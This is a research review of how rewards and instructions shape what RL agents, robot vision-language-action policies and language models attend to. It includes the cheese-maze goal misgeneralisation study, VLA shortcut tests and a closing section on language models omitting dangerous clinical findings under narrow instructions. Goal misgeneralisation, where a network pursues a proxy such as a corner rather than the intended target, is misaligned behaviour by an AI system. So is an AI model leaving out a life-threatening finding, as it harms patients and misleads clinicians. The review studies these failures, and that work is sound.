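All these agents played the same game for the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which features an agent uses. To show that changing the reward changes the features used, a study therefore has to find larger differences between agents trained on different rewards than among agents trained on the same one.

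### Two rewards for the same frames

Beylier and colleagues compared agents trained with different rewards on a version of Pong that has two balls. The agent always earned the usual reward for the first ball. In one condition the second ball didn't affect reward, and in the other the agent also earned reward whenever that ball bounced off its paddle. The pictures were the same in both conditions.

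The researchers trained 50 agents in each condition with the A2C algorithm. The agents attended mostly to the first ball when the second earned no reward, and mostly to the second when it did. The separation between the two groups was 0.97, on a scale where 0 means that agents with different rewards were as alike as agents with the same reward, and 1 means that the groups separated completely.

The difference also appeared in behaviour. In 100 trials per agent, 20 agents from each condition could reach either ball but not both, and they mostly went for the ball they attended to more. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change this preference, so the agents must have told the balls apart by something else, perhaps their movement. Agents that had never been rewarded for the second ball attended to it less but did not ignore it, and they sometimes played it.

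This is good evidence that reward changes which object an agent uses. With 50 agents per condition, random differences in the starting weights can't explain the result. Differences in training experience might explain it, because an agent that chases the second ball also sees more situations in which that ball is close to the paddle. The choice test shows which ball an agent goes for, but not how much a small change in one ball's position alters the action when everything else stays the same.

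In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues changed which features were correlated with reward. An agent controlling a simulated arm with muscles had to press whichever of four buttons a screen indicated. When the buttons never moved, the agent could find them from the sensed position of its arm, and it paid little visual attention to them. Agents trained with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres attended to the buttons more. They also scored far lower, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is partly between agents that had learned the task and agents that had not.

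### Editing the cheese in a maze network

Intervening on a network's internals can show more directly which features it uses. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner instead. This behaviour is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

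Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. The network therefore seems more likely to go to cheese behind a wall if the cheese is close in a straight line.

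They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A simpler account may fit these data just as well. The cheese and the corner could each contribute to the logits at every fork, with the cheese contributing less the further away it is. The network would then head for different destinations in different mazes without having any mechanism for switching goals.

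About halfway through the network, its hidden state consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values that covers the whole picture. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the action mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

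In one edit, Mini and colleagues changed a single value out of 32,768, setting one point in one of the cheese channels to a large positive number. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further that place was from the route to the top right corner, and at some places it failed.

To measure this, they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps on the direct route to each square. It was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These are per-step probabilities, so a network that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without an error only 1.3 percent of the time. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also encode where the cheese is.

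Mini and colleagues also made a steering vector by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a second vector by extending the maze further towards the corner. Adding this one drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. These one-sided effects suggest that neither vector simply controls the strength of a goal.

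Mini and colleagues' experiments show that the 11 channels represent the position of the cheese and that this position affects where the network goes. They describe the channels as representations of a goal, but a network trained to avoid cheese would need the same information and might well have similar channels. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, which also suggests that the subtraction changes what the network registers in the maze. To learn whether the goal changes these channels, one would have to train the same network for another reward and look for them again.

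### Colour or shape?

In the cheese maze, the intended feature was an object and the competing feature was a place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* varied the goal object itself. When the target was a red cross, for example, an agent could have learned to reach it by relying on its colour, its shape or both, because training never separated the two.

The researchers combined three colours and four shapes into 12 possible targets. They trained one agent on each target, then trained copies of every agent on a second target, for 108 agents in all. Each agent then faced every pair of 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, in 100 mazes per pair. The researchers measured its preferences by counting how often it reached one object before the other. These preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted on three quarters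 of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually had more influence than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of all, probably because the maze walls were also black.

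Red predicted reward equally well for both agents, but it gained much more influence in one because the diamond competed with it less strongly than the cross did. So how much a reward makes an agent rely on a feature depends on what else the agent could learn from, as with the lamp and the block.

### Predicting which feature wins

The researchers also built a model of this competition. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the target's value to a fixed ceiling and divides the increase among the target's features according to how easily the network learns each one. The model can also let training on one feature affect the value of another.

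The model's fitted learning strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. If all values start at zero and the effects between features are included, the model attributes 67 percent of a red cross's value to the cross, but only 44 percent of a red diamond's value to the diamond.

The same rule explains what happens when agents learn two targets in turn. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond each have a value of 0.5. A red cross then starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so it can gain only 0.5 more, and red and cross each gain 0.25.

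| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This explains the earlier finding that agents value the new feature of a second goal less when the two goals share a feature. In the trained agents, the value of the shared feature also rose, and features of the first target kept much of their value when the second target lacked them. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

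The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for every agent and predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of the clearer cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 percent of them, and a version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1 percent. Order therefore matters less overall than the examples with a shared feature suggest.

According to the model, adding a second, unrewarded object during training can also make an agent rely on the intended feature. If the agent always reaches one of the two objects, each training step raises the values of the target's features and lowers those of the other object's features by an equal amount, so the changes to any feature they share cancel out. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross should therefore learn to rely on the cross shape if the mazes always contain a red ring too, and on the color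 red if they always contain a blue cross. When the researchers fitted the model only on agents trained without a second object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained with one about as well as a model fitted on all the agents.

These agents provide the broadest evidence that different rewards lead agents to use different features, since they all faced the same pairs of objects. The evidence is behavioural and covers only one kind of network. The researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, so a surprising result for a single agent may be due to chance in its starting weights. The general patterns are more reliable because they average over many agents.

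### Building selection into the network

Some designers also use the network's architecture to help select features. The early-fusion network of Walsman and colleagues gives every region of an early feature map a copy of the request, so all later layers can use the request as they process the picture. Two of the networks they compared it with use the request to weight the regions of a finished feature map.

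On a table with four objects and one request, these two attention networks eventually did as well as early fusion. With twelve objects and three requests, the early-fusion network learned much faster than the others and reached a higher score. At the smallest size tested, an attention network scored only half as high as the early-fusion one, even after twice as much training.

These agents learned by imitating an expert program rather than from reward, but their training randomized the objects and requests, which could also be done with reward-trained agents. The target in one episode could be a distraction in the next, so an agent couldn't succeed by always preferring the same object and had to use the request.

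Eftekhar, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI*, trained agents with reward to find objects in simulated houses. At each step, the agent combines the camera image, the name of the target and its last action into a list E of 1,568 numbers. The researchers inserted a bottleneck between E and the part of the agent that remembers and acts. It contains 256 learned codes cᵢ, each a list of 10 numbers. A small network computes a weight pᵢ for each code from E, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on

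h = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

A final layer expands h again, but everything the agent learns from a frame must first be encoded in those 10 numbers. Since the codes are trained on reward along with the rest of the network, they should come to hold information that helps the agent find the target.

The bottleneck raised the success rate on four sets of houses by 2.5 to 8.4 percentage points. On the houses most like those in training, the rate rose from 67.7 to 73.7 percent. The agents also needed fewer steps, mainly because they turned around less. A standard measure that combines success with route length fell slightly on all four sets, so the successful routes weren't more direct. When the researchers moved the agents to another simulator and retrained only a small part of them, the success rate was 50.3 percent with the bottleneck and 36.5 percent without it. When they retrained the whole agent, it did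 better without the bottleneck, succeeding 58 percent of the time compared with 55 percent with it.

Eftekhar and colleagues report that the bottleneck holds more information about the task, such as the distance to the target, and much less about other objects in view. This fits the idea that training on reward preserves useful information. But the agent without the bottleneck also receives the name of its target, so the comparison measures the benefit of compression, not of knowing the goal. The bottleneck's ten numbers also couldn't describe a whole room under any goal. Testing the more specific claim, that the representation holds less information about a mug when the agent is looking for keys than when it is looking for a mug, requires showing the agent the same frame with each target.

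Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, removed information without any goal input. Their agents play games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates new levels at random. The agent turns a frame into tokens and processes them with attention, but for every pair of tokens a learned function also gives the probability of keeping the connection between them. A random draw then keeps or deletes it. Training adds the penalty

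(α − n/N)²

to the usual objective, where n is the number of open routes from the input to the output, N is the largest possible number and α is the share that the designer wants to keep, usually 5 percent.

Earlier methods computed a pixel mask from the whole picture, so an unfamiliar background could disturb the mask. In the first layer of this design, each decision depends on only two tokens, so a change elsewhere in the picture can't affect it. After training on 200 levels, the sparse agents had higher average scores on new levels than agents with ordinary attention in all ten games. The table shows three of the games.

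| Average score | Ordinary attention, training levels | Sparse attention, training levels | Ordinary attention, new levels | Sparse attention, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 13.24 | 3.85 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 26.51 | 11.32 | 21.61 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 9.77 | 4.88 | 5.41 |

Horsch and colleagues present the gains as better generalisation. But in these games, scores on the training levels rose at least as much as scores on new ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning the game better. In the maze game, the gap between training levels and new levels widened from 0.9 to 4.4. The mask changes with the situation, but each agent had a single reward throughout, so the experiments can show that ignoring most of the picture helps, but not that a different goal would change what the agent ignores.

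### The same scene under two goals

None of these studies takes one reward-trained network, keeps the picture fixed, changes the goal and measures how much each feature then affects the action. Beylier and colleagues' Pong experiment comes closest, but it compares separate networks. Walsman and colleagues gave one network different requests but did not vary the features of a scene one at a time.

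The colour-and-shape maze would need only a few changes. The agent would receive a goal input naming a colour or shape, such as "red" or "cross". Each training maze would contain several objects with independently chosen colours, shapes and positions, and the goal would be chosen independently of the maze. Every object would then be a target in some episodes and a distraction in others.

After training, the researcher would freeze the network and place the agent at a fork with a red ring on the left and a blue cross on the right. Let M be the logit for stepping left minus the logit for stepping right. Swapping only the colours should reverse the sign of M when the goal is "red" and leave M unchanged when the goal is "cross". If M goes from 4 to −4 under "red" and stays at −4 under "cross", the goal-by-feature interaction has a size of 8. Swapping only the shapes should leave M unchanged under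 "red" and reverse its sign under "cross". Training the agent on two different input codes for "red" would also show how much of any effect comes from the code itself.

Mini and colleagues' method would then help to find where the network selects the feature that matters for its goal. Some channels will probably track the cross. If they respond to it equally under both goals, the selection happens after that layer. If they respond less when the goal is "red", the goal has changed how the network represents the image by that layer. Patching those channels' activations from a "cross" run into a "red" run would show whether later layers use the difference.

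Researchers need a different comparison to study goals that networks learn through reward. They could train pairs of networks from identical starting weights on the same recorded episodes, scoring the episodes with a different reward for each network in a pair. This would remove the difference in experience that complicates the Pong result. They would need many pairs, each pair with different starting weights, to compare the effect of the reward with the effect of the starting weights. They would also have to repeat the experiment with more than one training algorithm, since algorithms that learn from recorded episodes may themselves affect which features a network attends to. Beylier and colleagues attribute the attention that DQN agents paid to the bricks partly to the reuse of stored experience.

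## Do robot policies look for the object they are told to find?

Unlike most of the reward-trained agents above, a robot policy can receive a new goal with every request. Many policies that accept requests in ordinary language are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

### From pictures and words to movement

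A VLA typically contains a vision-language model, which turns the images and the instruction into tokens. In many recent designs, a smaller network called the action expert reads these tokens and produces the movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 work this way.

Both models generate movements by flow matching. In training, the action expert receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement a₁ and random noise a₀,

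aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

and learns to predict the difference a₁ − a₀, known as the velocity. To act, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the velocity v that it predicts:

a ← a + δv

In π0.5, ten such steps turn the noise into ten actions. The robot carries out the first five, and then the model starts again with new camera images. The noise doesn't depend on the instruction, so the instruction can change the movement only by changing v.

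In π0.5, the action tokens can attend directly to the instruction tokens. The image tokens can too, because the model has no causal mask between image and instruction tokens. The instruction can therefore affect the robot's movement both directly and by changing the image tokens that the action tokens attend to.

### When the scene gives the task away

People who record demonstrations often repeat one task many times in the same setting, so a cabinet in the picture nearly always means that the instruction is to open it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the consequence with an inequality from information theory:

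I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a give about each other once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the scene. If every scene comes with a single instruction, the right side is zero, and reading the instruction can't improve the prediction of any demonstrated action. If every scene comes with two equally likely instructions, the right side is one bit.

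Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

| Success on LIBERO (%) | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
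| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

Only in the Goal tasks does the same scene come with several different requests, and there the model without instructions almost always failed.

The model in the right-hand column never received an instruction, so its success shows that most of these tasks don't require one. Lian and colleagues take these results to show that standard VLAs often ignore language, but a model that did receive instructions may still have learned to use them. The ordinary model clearly used them in the Goal tasks, since it could hardly have reached 97.4 percent otherwise. Testing whether it uses them in the other tasks requires giving it an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

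Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report such conflicts for two kinds of robot policy. One kind completed the instructed task on 97 percent of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, and on none where the layout also identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98 percent and zero, so the same network can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another. The other kind, π0.5, still followed a swapped instruction 28 percent of the time in the scenes where the layout identified the task, and completed neither task 42 percent of the time.

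A policy can also neglect a visual cue and rely on the instructions. Xie and Alanwar put a visual tag identifying the task in every training picture, but the policy never learned to use it. They explain that the instructions were already enough to fit the data, so using the tag would not have improved the fit.

### Moving the object and changing the request

A robot that goes to the wrong place may be following the scene, or it may have learned where the named object usually stands. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) designed two tests that together separate these explanations, and ran them on six VLAs. They recorded where the gripper first closed rather than whether the robot finished the task, because a robot can find the right object and then drop it.

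Their scenes came from LIBERO's Object tasks, in which the arm puts a grocery item into a basket. Suppose the soup was at place A in every soup demonstration and the butter was at place B in every butter demonstration. In the first test, the researchers swap the butter with another item and still ask for butter. A robot that has learned to find butter should go to the butter's new position, while a robot that relies on either kind of memory should go to B.

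In the second test, the researchers keep the scene from the soup demonstrations, in which some butter happens to stand at a third place, C, but ask for the butter. A robot that goes to A is using a *scene shortcut*, doing whatever the scene usually calls for. A robot that goes to B is using an *instruction shortcut*, responding to the word "butter" by going where butter stood in training. Only a robot that locates the butter in the picture should go to C.

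When the requested object moved, five of the six models closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never closed it on the object. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the object in 42. The table shows what happened when the request changed.

| First gripper closure after a new request | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
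|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly show the scene shortcut, and the other three, all π models, mostly show the instruction shortcut. The π models respond to the goal much like the additive robot in the two-block example, in which the word "red" adds a lean towards where the red block used to be. If someone changed only the request, the arm would go somewhere else, and the π models would appear to follow instructions.

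These rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Every Object task in LIBERO puts the requested item in one of only two fixed places, so memorizing the place is easy and works perfectly in training. Memorizing would help much less if the demonstrations showed the butter in hundreds of positions.

### Attention follows the object while the arm does not

Only π0.5 reached moved objects with any regularity, so Zhang and colleagues examined whether its attention follows them. They measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to the image patches that show the object, relative to the average patch. Across nine objects they had moved, these patches received 6.4 times the average attention in π0.5. When the instruction named a different object, the same patches received 1.3 times the average, so the extra attention depends on the instruction. In the four other models measured this way,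 the named object's patches received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

Attention and behaviour differ most when the request changes. In those scenes, π0.5's attention from the name was 4.5 times the average on the requested object and 2.3 times the average at its old place. Yet the arm reached the requested object in 2 of 200 episodes and went to the old place in 157, the opposite of what a researcher would have predicted from the attention maps alone.

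Part of the difference between the models comes from their earlier training. The π models are all built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model in which attention from an object's name also follows the object when it is moved. π0.5 still had this ability after its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. All three then learned the LIBERO tasks from the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't explain why only π0.5 has the ability.

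The instruction also changes π0.5's image tokens. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the requested object's name with that of another object in view, the keys and values of the image tokens typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much on those two objects as elsewhere in the picture. In π0, they changed only about half as much on the two objects as elsewhere. So in π0.5, as in the vision-language models that Song and colleagues studied, the goal affects the image tokens unevenly.

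### Blocking two routes from the instruction to the movement

The name's attention could follow the object without affecting the arm. To test this, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction can reach the action tokens. Blocking the image route stops image tokens from attending to the instruction, and blocking the direct route stops action tokens from attending to it. They left the images and the instruction unchanged.

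They used the test with moved objects and counted reaches more strictly than before. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where another task's object had been in training, so a robot might reach it from memory. The strict count leaves out reaches in those two tasks but keeps all 200 episodes in the total. The last column counts completions in all five tasks, so it can exceed the number of reaches.

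| π0.5, route blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image route removed every reach for the moved object, so the instruction's effect on the image tokens helps guide the arm there. Blocking the direct route more than doubled these reaches and halved the gripper closures at the old place. The instruction's direct effect therefore works against reaching the moved object, and it is usually the stronger of the two.

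Masks can damage a network in ways unrelated to the hypothesis, but the controls here are good. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. In a larger repeat, it did so in 213 of 250 with the image route blocked. Either route can guide the arm when the object is in its usual place, so those scenes don't show that the two routes guide it differently.

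Zhang and colleagues also tested what information the action tokens get directly from the instruction. They let the image tokens attend to an instruction to fetch the orange juice while the action tokens attended to an instruction to fetch something else. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed at the other object's usual place. It never did so when the action tokens also attended to the orange juice instruction, or to no instruction. In a second task, with alphabet soup, the arm wasn't drawn to the other object's usual place, so the effect varies between objects.

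The direct route causes only part of the error. With both routes blocked, the action tokens receive nothing from the instruction, yet the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. Something in the scene must be causing the arm to go there, so π0.5 seems to have a scene shortcut as well as an instruction shortcut.

The two routes also do different things in different models. With nothing blocked, π0 closed the gripper at the old place 197 times out of 200, compared with 198 when the direct route was blocked and 126 when the image route was blocked. So the image route apparently contributes to π0's tendency to go to the old place. Zhang and colleagues call this route the grounding pathway, but the name fits only models like π0.5, in which training has made the route carry the object's position.

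Here too, attention does not track the action. When the researchers blocked the direct route in π0.5, the arm reached the moved object more than twice as often, but the action tokens' attention to that object barely changed, at 1.04 times its previous value in the typical episode.

Zhang and colleagues also describe patching experiments by Swann and colleagues (2026), who took π0.5's image tokens from a run with one instruction and put them into a run with another. This could redirect the arm to the first instruction's target. This result supports a causal role for recoding more directly than masking does, because patching transfers specific information instead of only removing it. Swann and colleagues also found the target's location in other tokens, so π0.5 doesn't represent it only in the image tokens.

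### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two masks into a method for correcting the arm's movement without further training, which they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. At every step of flow matching, the model predicts the velocity three times: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and once with the direct route blocked. Subtracting each blocked prediction from the normal one gives the effect of that route:

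v_g = v − v(image route blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

The arm then follows

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1, which amplifies the image route's effect and removes the effect of the direct route.

Suppose the arm moves in one dimension, with positive velocities taking it toward the butter's new position and negative velocities toward its old one. If v is −1, but would be −1.5 with the image route blocked and 0.2 with the direct route blocked, then v_g is 0.5 and v_d is −1.2. The corrected velocity is −1 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, so the arm reverses and moves toward the new position.

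Earlier methods amplify the effect of the whole instruction. In this example, if the two effects are additive, the velocity is −0.3 without any instruction, and the whole instruction contributes −0.7, for a total of −1.0. Adding another 1.5 times the instruction's contribution gives −2.05, which sends the arm to the old place faster. One such method, CAG, had a similar effect on π0.5. It reduced the policy's reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and most of the other gripper closures were on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

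On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the requested object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, using the looser count of reaches. Task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. On the unaltered LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers had chosen a and b partly on the same episodes, but the method also raised reaching from 18.2 to 42.5 percent on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those.

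The guidance helped much more with some objects than with others. The robot reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none, but in four of the ten tasks it still reached the object at most once in 50 episodes. One of these objects was the barbecue sauce, which π0.5 didn't attend to when given its name, and the method can only strengthen a signal that the model already has. With π0, the robot reached the object in only 6 of 500 episodes, up from none.

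The gain was also much smaller when the request changed and the objects stayed in place. The reaching rate rose from 44.6 to 50.4 percent, averaged over three groups of LIBERO tasks. Moving an object tests whether the robot can find the same goal in a new place, so progress there doesn't guarantee that the robot gets better at choosing a different object when the request changes.

The object's distance from its usual place also matters. In separate tasks with objects more than 30 centimetres from their usual places, the guidance raised the rate at which the robot reached the object from 24 to 50 percent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the image route's effect with a push in the true direction of the object, the rate rose to 81 percent. Many of the remaining failures therefore come from a weak or misdirected signal rather than an inability to move the arm that far.

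### Which words change the movement?

Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions while keeping the camera images fixed, and showed where in the action expert different kinds of wording have an effect. They patched each layer of the action experts in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks.

Reversing a direction, such as from "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Deleting the instruction also had a strong effect, especially in GR00T's late layers. Replacing a noun with the name of an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it was about the same as replacing the noun with a synonym. A synonym changes only the wording, so this result gives little sign that GR00T's movements depended on which object the instruction named.

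The choice of tasks may explain much of this. The recordings came from LIBERO's Long tasks, where the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions still succeeded 86 percent of the time. If the scene already identifies the objects, naming them adds little information. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues changed the named object, π0.5 usually went to a different place.

GR00T's action expert has 32 layers. Every second layer receives information from the vision-language model, but only every fourth receives the instruction's own tokens. The effects of wording were concentrated in roughly the first ten layers, and the effects of reversed directions peaked at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, the estimated effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. These estimates are much less trustworthy than the GR00T results because they come from attribution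 patching, which agreed poorly with real patches in π0.5. For reversed directions, it estimated effects near zero in four layers where real patches had large effects.

GR00T is also the policy in which reversing directions strongly affected the output but changed centred kernel alignment (CKA) comparatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have similar internal representations, so swapping them moves the hidden state only slightly, but in a direction to which the output is very sensitive.

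Another explanation is the way CKA works. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state is +1 when the instruction contains "left" and −1 when it contains "right", that the output depends on this coordinate, and that the other coordinates describe the scene. Reversing the direction in every instruction flips this coordinate's sign in every hidden state. CKA uses only the products of pairs of hidden states, and (−1) × (−1) equals 1 × 1, so CKA stays at exactly 1 even though every movement reverses. Deleting the instruction would instead remove the difference between the "left" and "right" hidden states, which CKA can detect. CKA may therefore change little even when the feature that the instruction controls reverses completely. Projecting the hidden states onto the difference between "left" and "right" would reveal the reversal.

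### Can training make robots use the instruction?

Lian and colleagues recommend recording more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where the same objects allow several tasks and the robot can tell which one to do only from the instruction. This addresses the cause directly, but adding some ambiguous scenes to an existing collection may not be enough. Xie and Alanwar trained a single policy on an ambiguous scene and several unambiguous ones, and it learned to follow instructions in the ambiguous scene but still neglected them in the others.

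For existing recordings, Lian and colleagues propose changing the training objective. Their method, LangForce, aims to reward a movement for being more likely given the picture and the instruction than given the picture alone:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

If a movement has a probability of 0.8 given the picture alone and the instruction doesn't change that probability, the reward is log 1 = 0. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4.

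A VLA trained this way succeeded on 66.5 percent of trials in a simulated test unlike its training scenes, compared with 55.2 percent for the ordinary version. On a real arm that picked up vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71. These gains are substantial, but it isn't clear that they come from the proposed mechanism. The method scores how well the instruction can be predicted from a set of tokens that receive information only from the picture. This favors tokens that capture visual clues about the task, which isn't the same as rewarding a movement for following the instruction. The success rates also don't separate choosing the right object from grasping it, so the two tests by Zhang and colleagues would be a useful addition.

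RSS, a method that involves further training of π0.5, has already been tested with moved objects. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached 78.8 percent of them in the Object tasks, compared with 52.6 percent for their own method. On another group of tasks, RSS reached 66.8 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for theirs.

In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) study a similar problem in the video game Minecraft, with agents whose goal is given as a picture of the target instead of an instruction. In training, this picture usually comes from the same game world as the demonstration, so an agent can learn to match the background. Seo and Yoon took each goal picture from a different world that contained the same kind of target. They also trained the network to mark the target in its current view, or to mark nothing when the target was out of sight, and passed the result to the part that chooses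 actions.

Passing it on seems important, since π0.5 shows that a network can locate its target without using that information to determine the movement. These changes, along with another that distinguishes searching, approaching and interacting, led to success in 39.0 to 47.5 percent of episodes on three kinds of short task, 1.7 to 2.4 times the rate of the best alternative. An episode counted as a failure if the agent interacted with the wrong kind of object along the way, so an agent couldn't score well by trying everything it came across.

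## Does a narrow task make a model leave out what lies outside it?

Many of the robot policies above failed to use the object their instruction named. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by handling what its instruction names correctly but leaving out something more important next to it. Psychologists call a similar failure in people *inattentional blindness*, which means not noticing a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else.

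### The gorilla and the attentional set

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the human experiments. In the best-known one, by Simons and Chabris (1999), people watched a video and counted how often the players in white shirts passed a ball, while ignoring the players in black. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

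What people notice depends partly on their task. When people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones, they noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. When they tracked the white shapes, the pattern reversed. Psychologists explain this by the *attentional set*, what the task has prepared a person to treat as relevant. The reversal is also a clear example of a goal-by-feature interaction, in which a feature's effect depends on the goal.

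Experts also miss things outside their task. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. In a later study with a more realistic unexpected item, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for nodules didn't report a large breast mass.

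Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine test of inattentional blindness. The object must be unexpected, people must be able to do the main task without noticing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly, usually by asking about it afterwards. A direct measure is needed because someone's count of the passes doesn't show whether they saw the gorilla.

The wording of the question also matters. In one experiment, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Only 4 reported anything unusual, but more specific questions showed that 13 had noticed at least one of the two. Some studies add a final trial in which people only look for the object, to check that they can detect it.

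### A second danger in the radiology text

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, adapted this design to language models and vision-language models. Each item is a text or picture that contains the thing the task is about and something else worth reporting. Let R_open be 1 if the model reports the second thing when an open instruction asks for everything important, and 0 if it doesn't. Let R_task be the same for a narrow instruction. The *inattentional gap* for that model and item is

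gap = R_open − R_task

Shin's definition counts only items that the model reports under the open instruction (R_open = 1), so a finding the model never reports can't count as an omission caused by the task. The open instruction has the same purpose as the final trial in the human studies.

This rule can exaggerate the gap, because when R_open is 1, the gap can only be 0 or 1. A model that mentioned a finding at random half the time under both instructions would have an average gap of 0.5. This hardly matters for the texts, because the models reported almost everything in them under the open instruction.

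The 64 texts paired each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the lung and heart). When told to report all clinically significant findings, all four models reported the dangerous one in about 100 percent of texts. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8 percent of texts, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, no model reported the dangerous finding in any text.

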